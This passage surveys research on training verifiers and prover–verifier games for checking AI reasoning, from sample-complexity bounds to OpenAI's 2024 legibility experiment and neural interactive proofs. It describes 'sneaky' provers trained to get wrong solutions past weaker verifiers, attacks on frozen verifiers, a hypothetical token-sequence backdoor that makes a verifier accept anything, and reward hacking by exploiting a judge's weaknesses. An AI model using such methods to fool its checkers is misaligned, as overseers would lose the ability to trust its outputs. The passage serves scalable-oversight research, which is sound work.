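The number of examples now grows with n instead of its logarithm, because the verifier rejects a solution if even one candidate does. If a million candidates each wrongly reject a different millionth of the correct solutions, together they reject all of them. The proof therefore considers sets of candidates. If the candidates in a set together reject more than a fraction p of correct solutions, they all survive m examples with probability at most e^(−pm). There are 2ⁿ sets, so the probability that any such set survives is at most 2ⁿ · e^(−pm). Setting this equal to δ gives m = (n · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/p.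 The proof uses p = ηε, because a verifier that rejected more than a fraction η of correct solutions on more than a fraction ε of problems would reject more than a fraction ηε of all correct solutions.

For a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the requirements compare as follows, ignoring constants:

| | Simple verifier | Trustable, all solutions known | Trustable, one random solution known |
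|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Traces with the first faulty step marked | Problems with all their solutions | Problems with one solution each |
| Faulty traces | Rejects most of those from D | Rejects all of them on most problems | Rejects all of them on every problem |
| Correct traces | Accepts most of those from D | Accepts all of them on most problems | Accepts most of them on most problems |
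| Bound | (ln n + ln(1/δ))/ε | (ln n + ln(1/δ))/ε | n/(ηε) |
| Examples | 1,700 | 1,700 | 100 million, or a billion if η = 0.1 |

Balcan and colleagues prove that the growth with n is unavoidable in general. Their example has a single problem and divides all possible traces into n groups of about equal size. Each candidate rejects exactly one group. One group, chosen at random, is faulty, and the learner sees only correct traces from the others. After n/4 examples, at least three quarters of the groups are still unseen, and the faulty one could be any of them. A verifier that accepts half of the correct traces must accept traces from at least a third of the unseen groups, so it accepts a faulty trace with probability at least 1/3. A million candidates therefore require more than 250,000 examples, whatever the learning method. The lower bound doesn't show that the further factor of 1/ε, which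 leads to 100 million, is also necessary.

In this example, one labelled faulty trace would identify the faulty group. The problem is hard because the learner sees only some of the correct solutions and no faulty ones. If it had the complete list of correct solutions, it could conclude that every other trace is faulty.

A much smaller bound holds for some classes. Suppose there are 20 possible axioms, and for every subset of them H contains a candidate that accepts exactly the traces using only those axioms, which makes about a million candidates. The traces that two candidates both accept use only the axioms they share, and some candidate in H accepts exactly those traces. Balcan and colleagues show that a logarithmic bound applies whenever a class has this property. With η = 0.1, about 17,000 solutions are then enough, instead of a billion. The learner only has to record which axioms appear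 in the solutions it is given.

Learning to answer questions can take far fewer examples than learning to verify answers. Joshi and colleagues also give the learner one correct answer per question, and they assume that one of n candidate rules describes which answers are correct. Their method needs on the order of (log n)/ε examples to learn to answer all but a fraction ε of questions correctly, however many correct answers there are. It only has to find one correct answer to each question, while a verifier has to judge any answer a prover might send. A developer may therefore have plenty of data to train a prover but far too little to train a sound verifier.

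### Learning from the prover's own attempts

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) let the verifier keep learning as it judges reasoning traces. The traces can now come from any source, including a prover that adapts to earlier verdicts. After each verdict, an expert reveals the first faulty step, and the verifier can update. The theory counts soundness mistakes, where the verifier accepts a faulty step, and completeness mistakes, where it rejects a correct one.

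If both kinds are acceptable, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have agreed with the expert so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with a million candidates it makes at most 19 mistakes. A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake has to reject a step as soon as one remaining candidate objects. Each of its mistakes may eliminate only one candidate, so it can make up to 999,999. Between these extremes, the verifier can have a budget of k soundness mistakes. The total number of mistakes is then at most the largest m for which

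C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ n,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i out of m items. For a million candidates this gives:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes in total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

A verifier is much easier to learn if it is allowed a single soundness mistake. In one worst case for the strict verifier, each candidate verifier rejects exactly one trace. A verifier that accepts everything would make only one mistake in this case, because the expert's correction reveals the faulty trace, and such a mistake does little harm during training.

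*Verify to Amplify* then uses the verifier to improve a weak model. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right when all earlier steps are correct. It might complete a ten-step solution only once in 1,024 attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model has up to 20 tries per step, the probability that it gets stuck is at most about one in 100,000. With a learned verifier, the combined system outputs either a solution or "I don't know". The probability of a wrong solution depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes, and is zero if it makes none.

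Unless the verifier is perfectly sound, this guarantee holds only for new problems from the same distribution, and only when the model that took part in training is the one solving them. That model may react to rejections within a problem, but the guarantee no longer applies if someone trains it further.

The verifier also has to learn from its own mistakes. Training it on records of a perfect expert checking the model's steps is simpler but can work badly. *Verify to Amplify* gives an example in which the model behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, and after that often proposes one particular faulty step. The expert never rejects a correct step, so the faulty one hardly ever appears in the records. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 and 100,000 training examples, a verifier trained on the records either rejects a substantial share of correct work or accepts wrong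 solutions at a rate on the order of 1%. With interactive training, the rate is on the order of 0.001%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If each problem has only a few correct solutions, a stored list of them can supply the corrections for interactive training in place of a live expert.

### If no candidate is perfect

All these guarantees assume that H contains a perfect verifier, which is doubtful for language models. In an appendix, the 2025 paper by Balcan and colleagues drops this assumption for simple verifiers and for trustable verifiers with complete lists of solutions. The learned verifier's error is then at most ε above that of the best candidate, but the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which raises it from 1,700 to about 168,000. If the best candidate fails on 5% of problems, the learned one may fail on 6%. For a trustable verifier, failing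 on a problem can mean accepting a single faulty trace among an enormous number. Random testing would probably miss that trace, but a prover trained against the verifier might find it.

Balcan and colleagues also consider a class of a few language models used as verifiers. With ten models, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, even the bound that grows with n requires only about 10,000 correct solutions. However, one of the ten models must judge every step of every trace correctly. If all ten miss division by zero, a verifier that requires all ten to accept will still accept the proof that 5 = 7. More correct solutions would not expose the flaw, because no correct solution divides by zero.

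## Games between a trained prover and a trained verifier

If every candidate verifier misses division by zero, additional correct solutions won't reveal the flaw, but a prover rewarded whenever a false claim passes may well find it. A developer can then add the prover's false proofs to the verifier's training data and repeat the process. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a game between two neural networks and worked out which rules lead to a complete and sound proof system.

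### Players and payoffs

The game is about yes-or-no questions. The prover reads an input x and sends one message. The verifier reads x and the message and outputs v, the probability that it gives to the answer "yes". It is weaker than the prover, for instance because it is a smaller network or can look at only part of x. Each player has a loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

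- **Verifier:** −log v if the correct answer is yes, and −log(1 − v) if it is no.
- **Prover:** −log v in both cases.

The prover therefore always argues for "yes". Both players benefit from a convincing proof if "yes" is correct, but their interests are opposed if it is wrong. Using base-2 logarithms, a player's loss is about 0.01 when the verifier assigns 99% probability to the answer that player needs, 1 when it assigns 50%, and 6.6 when it assigns 1%.

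Anil and colleagues looked for a verifier that is complete and sound with no error allowed. They studied only single-message proofs, as in NP. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day generalized the game to other forms of interaction, including some with more than one prover.

### Who commits first

A player's strategy is its full set of parameters, which determines how it responds to every input. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its loss by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will then choose the best reply. Paradise summarizes the results for these equilibria in his slides roughly as follows:

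| Who commits first? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Is every complete and sound system an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Yes | Yes |
| Prover | No | No |
| Neither (simultaneous choice) | No | Yes |

In all three rows, the verifier commits to a strategy before it sees the problem. Otherwise, it could choose the strategy "always answer yes" for a problem whose answer is yes, and ignore the proof. Anil and colleagues call this the trivial verifier, and avoiding it rules out four of the eight orders of moves.

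The argument for the first row assumes that the verifier can implement at least one complete and sound rule, v\*, and that every input has some chance of occurring. If the verifier commits to v\*, the prover's best reply is to send valid proofs of all true claims, since no message will make v\* accept a false one. The verifier's loss is then zero, so it cannot do better by changing its rule, and the two strategies form an equilibrium.

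If the verifier commits to a rule that is incomplete or unsound, either no message can prove some true claim, or the prover will find a message that convinces the verifier of a false one. In both cases the verifier's loss is above zero. Switching to v\* would reduce it to zero, because the prover would adapt and send valid proofs, so the faulty rule can't be part of an equilibrium. When both players choose at the same time, the verifier can't count on the prover to adapt, so this argument no longer rules out a faulty rule.

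### A small example of a bad equilibrium

Anil and colleagues illustrate the other two rows with a toy problem. Half of all claims are true, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. There are three possible messages, which we can think of as a proof, a confession and a blank page. The prover has two strategies:

- **Open:** send the proof if the claim is true and the confession if it is false.
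- **Blank:** always send the blank page.

To keep the losses finite, suppose that the verifier never gives "yes" a probability below 1% or above 99%. If the prover commits first, the verifier's best replies lead to these average losses:

| Prover's strategy | Verifier's probability of "yes" | Prover's loss | Verifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 99% after a proof, 1% after a confession | 3.33 | 0.01 |
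| Blank | Always 50% | 1 | 1 |

The prover does better with blank pages, which leave the verifier guessing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true. The failure depends on the prover's payoff being the logarithm of the probability of "yes", which heavily penalizes a confident "no". If the payoff were the probability itself, both strategies would average 50%.

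If the verifier moves first, it can commit to giving 99% after a proof and 1% after anything else. The prover's loss is still 3.33 with the open strategy but is now 6.64 with the blank one, so the prover sends proofs.

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, this good outcome is an equilibrium, but so is a bad one in which the prover always sends blank pages and the verifier always answers 50%. Sending proofs would not help the prover because the verifier ignores the messages, and reading the pages would not help the verifier because they are all blank. Every claim, true or false, has a 50% chance of passing. Both players would have to change at once to get out of this equilibrium, which Anil and colleagues call a coordination problem.

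Training can avoid the bad equilibrium in this example. Anil and colleagues prove that, if the prover may randomize among its messages, gradient descent on both players leads to the good outcome as long as the verifier learns fast enough. If the prover's updates instead account for how the verifier will respond, as they would for a prover that commits first, the prover ends up sending only blank pages. No comparable theorem covers large neural networks.

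### Attacking a frozen verifier

Training a verifier that commits first takes a lot of computation, because each change to the verifier would require finding the prover's best reply again. Anil and colleagues therefore updated the two networks in turn, which corresponds to a game where both players move simultaneously, and then tested whether the verifier could withstand a prover that adapts to it.

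Accuracy during training can't show this, because the verifier may have learned to recognize some habit of the current prover, such as a slightly different style of message for false claims, without checking any proofs. In the tests, the researchers froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover further against it and by directly adjusting the numbers in individual messages to make acceptance as likely as possible.

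In the harder of their two tasks, each 10 × 10 pixel image contains one small plus sign, which is red or blue. The prover always argues that it is blue. The verifier can examine only part of the image, but it can use the prover's message to choose where to look. The networks developed a protocol in which the prover sent the location of the plus and the verifier checked the colour there. If the plus was red, the prover instead sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

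For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained another verifier with a prover that always argued for the correct answer. Both verifiers accepted all true claims, but they differed on false ones:

| Training partner | False claims rejected after more prover training | False claims rejected after direct optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Prover that always argues for "blue" | 100% | 99% |
| Prover that always argues for the correct answer | 0% | 0% |

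(The paper labels these figures "precision", but a verifier that accepts everything would have a precision of 50% here. They fit the other term in its captions, "specificity", which is the share of false claims rejected.)

The second verifier was trained without false proofs, so its training did not reward checking. The first verifier's result is somewhat inflated because its performance fluctuated throughout training, and the researchers reported the version that did best under direct optimization, from the best of four runs. They also acknowledge that there may be false proofs that the verifier would accept but that are hard to find.

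### The legibility experiment of 2024

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried the game with language models at OpenAI to make solutions more legible, meaning easier to check. They first trained a model with reinforcement learning only to get the right final answers. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging such solutions as when judging less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's web summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

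The problems came from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems, plus 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT had generated. The prover now had to choose an answer as well as defend it, and the verifier scored the whole written solution. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier had only about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. They trained on separate halves of the problems. Each round had two phases:

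1. A fresh copy of the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. A fresh copy of the prover learned to play two roles, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover, it earned rewards for convincing correct solutions. As the "sneaky" prover, it earned rewards for convincing incorrect ones.

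The new prover's solutions then went into the verifier's training data for the next round, so that an old trick would no longer work.

A program marked a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one, even if the reasoning contained a faulty step. By this standard, a verifier that could solve the problems itself could be complete and sound without reading the reasoning.

### Why the reward departs from the theory

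Kirchner and colleagues prove a version of the result for verifiers that commit first. It assumes that a solution which fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) always earns more than one that doesn't, and that among fitting solutions a more convincing one earns more. The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first assumption. It subtracts the average score of a batch of solutions from each solution's score. A solution with a positive result earns that number if it fits the role and loses it if it doesn't, and all others earn −1. For a batch of four, the rewards might be:

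| Solution | Score minus average | Reward as helpful prover | Reward as sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Incorrect | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses more for an unconvincing correct solution than for a convincing incorrect one, so it has to learn to be convincing first.

Another reward, which did satisfy the assumptions, gave a solution its verifier score if it fit the prover's role and −2 otherwise. With this reward, later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles settled into different styles, so the verifier could recognize the sneaky prover without checking any mathematics. Consistent with this, a very small classifier could easily tell the two provers apart throughout training with this reward, whereas with the first reward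 its accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

### How robust the verifiers became

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers purely as attackers, using three rewards, and counted the training steps until an attack succeeded. Under two of the rewards, an attack counted as successful when the attacker was wrong on 95% of problems and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third rewarded the attacker only for the verifier's score, and an attack counted as successful if the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

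The attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, none of them succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

Training had problems when the verifier was very small or as large as the prover. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive filler. It answered "385 dollars" when asked for the age of somebody's father. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a prover of equal size can easily imitate the verifier's mistakes, but they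 could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. In OpenAI's example about the father's age, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and their father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 · 9 = 36. By round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and the father 75. That arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to check the solution against the question to notice the mistake.

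### What people could check in 45 seconds

The main purpose was to help people, and the models had received no human feedback on legibility. Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge each solution within 45 seconds, without a calculator or scratch paper. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements. Half of the solutions each person saw from a given model were correct, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

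Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they did as well as they had with the original model's solutions, which resembled human-written ones. The prover had also become much better at solving the problems, so it had gained accuracy without the loss of legibility that came with training for correct answers alone. The comparison excludes problems that the prover got right or wrong in all 128 attempts, which were about a third of the problems in each round and probably the easiest and hardest.

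The evidence on misleading solutions is weaker. In a pilot study, ten contractors judged the sneaky prover's solutions less and less accurately in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Practice should have improved their accuracy, but tiredness could explain the decline.

The same pilot included solutions from a simpler game without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. This game also made the verifier harder to fool, but it didn't significantly improve human accuracy. Making a verifier more robust therefore doesn't necessarily make solutions easier for people to check.

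### The accuracy cost of legibility

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses in becoming legible. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the 2024 model's accuracy was 60% after the game, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone. OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness did. These figures imply that the model solved about 40% of the problems before either kind of training.

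The true loss of accuracy may be smaller. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, and that one model could instead find the answer while another turned the working into a readable justification. They also could have stopped training for correctness earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but more legible.

### A solver and a translator

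Kim and Lee implement this separation by first training a solver only for accuracy and then freezing it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check. The translator is faithful if it always keeps the solver's final answer. The sneaky translator has to argue for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

This also requires a different definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues' definition requires the helpful prover to be right on every problem. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation whenever the solver's answer is right, and they keep the usual definition of soundness. Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits first, the three players are in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. At such an equilibrium, the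 verifier accepts all correct translated answers and no others, so the system's verifiability equals the solver's accuracy.

If the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to defend a wrong answer. The theorem assumes that it still gets a higher reward for being more convincing. In training, however, the reward for an above-average score changes sign in such cases, so among translations that score above average, the more convincing ones are penalized more. Those that score below average get a flat −2, an even larger penalty. Like the 2024 reward, this one departs from the assumptions of its theorem.

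The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with about 7 billion parameters, as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B, with about 1.5 billion, as the verifier. After two rounds on grade-school problems, the accuracies on 1,024 test problems were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

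The translator's faithfulness is enough to explain why the tax almost disappears. The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems, so it could change the accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A translator that copied the solver's text would have had no tax either.

There is little evidence that the translations are easier to check, which is what matters. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee also observed that translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they did not test them on people. The verifier was only about five times smaller than the translator, so it is unclear whether the results would hold for a size gap as large as the one in 2024.

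The 22.3% accuracy in the ordinary game may also overstate the tax. The prover in that game had to write its proof without first reasoning about the problem, which Kim and Lee name as another possible main cause of the low accuracy. A fairer test would let the ordinary prover reason privately first, which would also show how much of the benefit comes from having a separate translator.

### Resisting known attacks is weaker than soundness

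In the theorems about these games, no message can get a false claim accepted. The experiments show only that certain attackers, given a certain amount of training, failed to find such a message. The theorems don't carry over to the experiments, because they apply to exact equilibria and allow the prover to be any function from problems to solutions. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before it reaches one could behave unexpectedly.

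Suppose a verifier accepts any solution that contains one particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random five-token sequence matches it about once in 3 · 10²³ attempts. If nearly correct sequences don't raise the score, reinforcement learning has no signal to guide the search, so every attack in these experiments would probably fail. But anyone who learned the sequence could get every wrong answer accepted, so the soundness error is 1 even if no attack finds the sequence. Because failed attacks don't limit the soundness error, the earlier bound, by which a model is right on at least β − s of inputs, is of no use for these verifiers.

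Kirchner and colleagues reply that they don't need soundness against every conceivable prover. They want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training, so the verifier only has to withstand the kind of model that will supply the answers. They therefore define soundness only against provers from the same model family. They concede that there is no simple way to test even this, but argue that a wider range of attacks would measure it better, and that the rising number of steps shows that fooling the verifier requires more computing power. Anil and colleagues have a similarly modest aim. Even if the protocol isn't mathematically sound, it should make the verifier more reliable than it would be alone.

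This is a reasonable standard for a developer who checks the answers of one fixed model that resembles the attackers. It gives less assurance if the model continues to train against the verifier or if users can add text to its solutions. It also doesn't automatically carry over to stronger models, which Kirchner and colleagues ultimately hope to make checkable. The developer can play the game again with each new prover, but if the verifier stays the same size, the gap between them grows. If the prover had ten times the compute, the ratio of verifier to prover compute would fall from 1:1,000 to 1:10,000, the ratio at which training broke down in 2024.

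## Comparing protocols on graph and code tasks

A verifier that is less capable than its prover might do better if it could ask questions. In the 2021 and 2024 games, the verifier received a single text and had to judge it without asking any. Hammond and Adam-Day generalized these games to allow several messages and more than one prover, and compared the resulting protocols on a graph problem and on Python programs.

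### One framework, several protocols

Each game starts with a claim drawn at random from the input distribution, such as "this program meets its specification". A schedule fixes who may send a message at each point and who can read it, and the verifier ends the game by accepting or rejecting. The framework requires that the verifier can't solve the problem when the provers send random messages, that any prover could solve it alone, and that their interests partly conflict. In every protocol the verifier's reward is for correct verdicts. The protocols differ in the following ways:

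| Protocol | Who sends what | What the provers want | Claims it covers in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | The prover sends one text | Acceptance | NP |
| Dialogue | The verifier asks and the prover replies, for several rounds | Acceptance | PSPACE |
| Cross-examination | The verifier questions two provers, who can't talk to each other | Acceptance, as a team | NEXP |
| Debate | Two provers argue for opposite verdicts | A verdict for their own side | PSPACE |
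| Merlin–Arthur | A helpful or a hostile prover, chosen at random, shows the verifier one feature of the input | Helpful: the right verdict. Hostile: a wrong one | MA |

The single-message protocol is Anil and colleagues' game. Debate comes from Irving and colleagues, and the Merlin–Arthur protocol comes from Wäldchen and colleagues. Dialogue and cross-examination (nip and mnip in the paper) are new. MA is the version of NP in which the verifier may use randomness. NEXP also contains claims whose written proofs may be exponentially long.

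Cross-examination is powerful because the verifier can question two provers separately and compare their answers. For example, it can ask one prover to trace a program on some input and ask the other for the value of a variable at one step. To pass this check with a false trace, the first prover has to match a reply it can't see.

In the Merlin–Arthur protocol, the verifier doesn't know which prover chose the feature. It may answer "not sure", and it is not penalized for this if the hostile prover chose the feature.

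### Average loss and worst-case loss

Anil and colleagues' theorem about verifiers that commit first assumes that some rule makes no mistakes at all. Since a soundness error of zero gives nothing beyond written proofs, Hammond and Adam-Day wanted to allow small errors, but then the theorem fails. Suppose half of all claims are true and the verifier can choose between two rules:

- Rule A accepts every true claim. It accepts each false claim with probability 40% at most, whatever the prover sends.
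- Rule B is right on 99% of inputs. The other 1% are false claims that a prover can always get it to accept.

Rule A errs on up to 20% of inputs and rule B on 1%, so a verifier that minimizes its average loss may well choose B. But B has a soundness error of 1, and running it again doesn't help. Ten runs of rule A, all of which have to succeed, reduce its soundness error to about one in 10,000. (The paper has its own counterexample, which doesn't work as printed because the prover could do better by switching to another of its three strategies.)

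The dialogue protocol therefore uses worst-case losses. Let c be the highest probability, over all true claims, that the verifier rejects, and let s be the highest probability, over all false claims, that it accepts. Then

- the verifier's loss is c + s, and
- the prover's loss is c − s.

Rule A now has a loss of at most 0.4 and rule B has a loss of 1, so the verifier prefers A. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that when the verifier commits first, the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid proof systems (those with c + s < 1). The same holds for cross-examination, where the provers may agree on a joint strategy beforehand.

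Validity in this sense is a weak requirement, since a verifier that accepts true claims 60% of the time and false ones 50% of the time meets it. Repetition can reduce the errors. If the verifier runs the protocol 1,000 times and requires at least 550 acceptances, both error rates fall below 1%. The theorem mostly restates the search for a proof system as a search for an approximate equilibrium, with the tolerance chosen to make the two match, and offers little in the way of a method for finding one.

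Finding the equilibrium is difficult because no sample shows a verifier's worst input. Hammond and Adam-Day consider two ways around this. The first assumes that similar inputs have similar error rates, and uses a sample large enough to contain a close neighbour of every possible input. If the inputs fall into 1,000 regions, the rarest with a probability of one in a million, their bound requires about 9.9 million examples to cover every region with 95% confidence. Inputs almost as bad as the worst must also be common enough to affect the average. These conditions suit programs poorly, since changing one character can turn a correct program into a faulty one.

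The other way is to add an adversary, a third player that picks the one true claim and the one false claim on which the verifier and prover do worst. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this game has the same equilibria for the original two players. The adversary must be able to produce any input along with its correct label. That is feasible for programs, since whoever inserts a bug knows the program is faulty, but harder for questions whose answers nobody knows.

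Training also has to let the verifier commit to a strategy first. The prover can take many learning steps for each step the verifier takes, and the verifier's update can include a term for how the prover would respond. Computing this term exactly is infeasible for a large prover, so Hammond and Adam-Day point to approximations. However, their experiments used standard training on average rewards, and they acknowledge that more advanced methods would have brought the results closer to the theory.

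### Graph isomorphism

In the first experiment, the prover claimed that two graphs were isomorphic. The data were 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 vertices, and half of the pairs were isomorphic. Both players were graph neural networks followed by a small transformer, and they could communicate only by naming vertices. Each layer of a graph neural network passes information between neighbouring vertices, so the number of layers limits how much of the graph's structure the network can detect. The prover had five of these layers and the verifier had two.

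Hammond and Adam-Day chose the non-isomorphic pairs to exploit this gap. One layer can distinguish the graphs in a tenth of these pairs, another fifth need two layers, and the rest need more. A two-layer verifier with this limitation can classify at most about 65% of all pairs correctly by itself.

Each protocol was trained ten times. With dialogue, the verifier learned to classify valid pairs almost perfectly, whereas the single message, debate and cross-examination brought no improvement. In the successful strategy, the verifier names a random vertex in one graph, the prover names its counterpart in the other, and the verifier compares their surroundings. One match is weak evidence that the graphs have the same structure. For example, every vertex in a hexagon or a pair of separate triangles has two neighbours, so any vertex the prover names looks right even though the graphs differ. Random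 graphs are rarely this symmetrical, so the strategy can work well on typical inputs without being sound on all of them.

The baseline was a prover that sent random messages. Compared with this baseline, interaction helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large enough to use the prover's replies. Accuracy also rose abruptly once the dataset reached about 10,000 pairs.

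In theory, a single message can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving a renaming of the vertices. The single-message protocol failed here because the prover couldn't fit a renaming of up to 11 vertices into its message, so the failure doesn't confirm that dialogue covers more claims. Cross-examination, the most powerful protocol in theory, also failed, which Hammond and Adam-Day attribute to the strategy being harder to learn with two provers.

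### Finding bugs in Python programs

The second experiment used language models and APPS, a collection of programming problems with human solutions and test cases. For each of 4,877 problems, Hammond and Adam-Day took two solutions and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, insert a subtle bug into one of them. They kept the faulty version only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one test. The median bug changed seven characters.

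GPT-4o-mini was also the verifier, and the larger GPT-4o was the prover. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so outsiders can't express the gap as a ratio, as Kirchner and colleagues did for their models. Neither model could run the program. In the dialogue protocol, the verifier was told that half of the programs were faulty and that the prover would argue for accepting every program.

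The models trained through eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round, they played the game, and each was then fine-tuned from scratch on the conversations in which it had earned a reward. On held-out problems, every protocol improved modestly on the baseline, a verifier trained alone. Dialogue and cross-examination gained the most, at around 11%. With about 975 test programs, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points, so a gain of this size is unlikely to be noise, but small differences between protocols could be.

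Training does not account for all of the benefit, because even the untrained verifier judged programs more accurately in a dialogue than alone at all three APPS difficulty levels.

Debate did worse because its verifier rejected too often, as did the verifier that trained alone. Expert iteration made this bias worse because only correct verdicts enter the training data. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of programs regardless of quality. Out of 100 programs, half of them faulty, it correctly rejects 40 and correctly accepts 10. Four fifths of the training examples are then rejections, so the verifier learns to keep rejecting.

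Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that debate also has a built-in bias on this task, because the prover arguing for rejection only has to point to one faulty line, while its opponent has to defend every line. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models that learn from another model's feedback, reports a similar asymmetry in mathematics, where it was considerably easier to train a debater to point out mistakes than to convince the judge of the true solution. It also describes exploiting the judge's weaknesses as the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the debaters.

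To correct the bias towards rejection, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the true one in some of the training conversations, starting at 80% and falling to none. The verifier that trained alone became much more accurate. Average accuracy under the interactive protocols changed little, rising for some and falling for others. The earlier lead of around 11% therefore arose partly because standard training had limited the accuracy of the verifier that trained alone.

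### Does the evidence support the theory?

The theorem is about worst-case loss, so Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each trained system ten times on every test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. Most protocols did significantly better than the lone verifier on this measure, and cross-examination did best. Every protocol improved with the corrected training, and debate did particularly well.

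This support is weaker than it appears, because a verifier can also score better on this measure by being inconsistent. A verifier that tosses a coin is right only half the time but is wrong ten times in a row on just 0.1% of programs, whereas one that always repeats its verdict and is right on 70% of programs is wrong every time on the other 30%. During training, the lone verifier's verdicts on a given program became nearly the same from run to run, while those of the interactive protocols mostly stayed as varied as before. Part of the difference could therefore come from conversations varying between runs rather than from better checking. Variation is useful only if the verifier is right more often than wrong on a given program, because a majority vote over several runs can then correct its errors.

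The worst-case loss also depends on the worst input and the best possible prover. One program on which the verifier is always wrong is enough to bring c or s close to 1. Hammond and Adam-Day tested their verifiers with the provers from training. They did not freeze the verifiers and train new attackers against them, as Anil and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues did, so their results provide little evidence about soundness.

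A conversation in ordinary language also lacks the easy way of checking replies that makes the classical protocols work. In the graph protocol of the 1980s, the verifier could compare each reply with its secret coin flip. A verifier that asks how a program handles negative numbers gets an explanation, which may be as hard to judge as the program itself. In one of the paper's sample debates, from before training, a prover argued that a solution might let an average fall outside the range from 3 to 5. The verifier rejected the solution even though the prover's own list of ten values averaged 4.4, which is within that range.

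The experiments show that a weaker model can judge programs better after questioning a stronger one whose objective is to get them accepted. The ranking of the protocols is less certain, because debate's results depended heavily on the training scheme. In their ICLR 2025 slides, Hammond and Adam-Day still describe their protocols as performing favourably and more robustly, but add that training algorithms need much more progress.

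### Later comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment. The closest comparison is research on judges helped by debaters, which ranks the protocols in the opposite order. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several studies of consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and answers the judge's questions, much as in the dialogue protocol. When the assigned answer was wrong half the time, both human and model judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. Human consultants often caused errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

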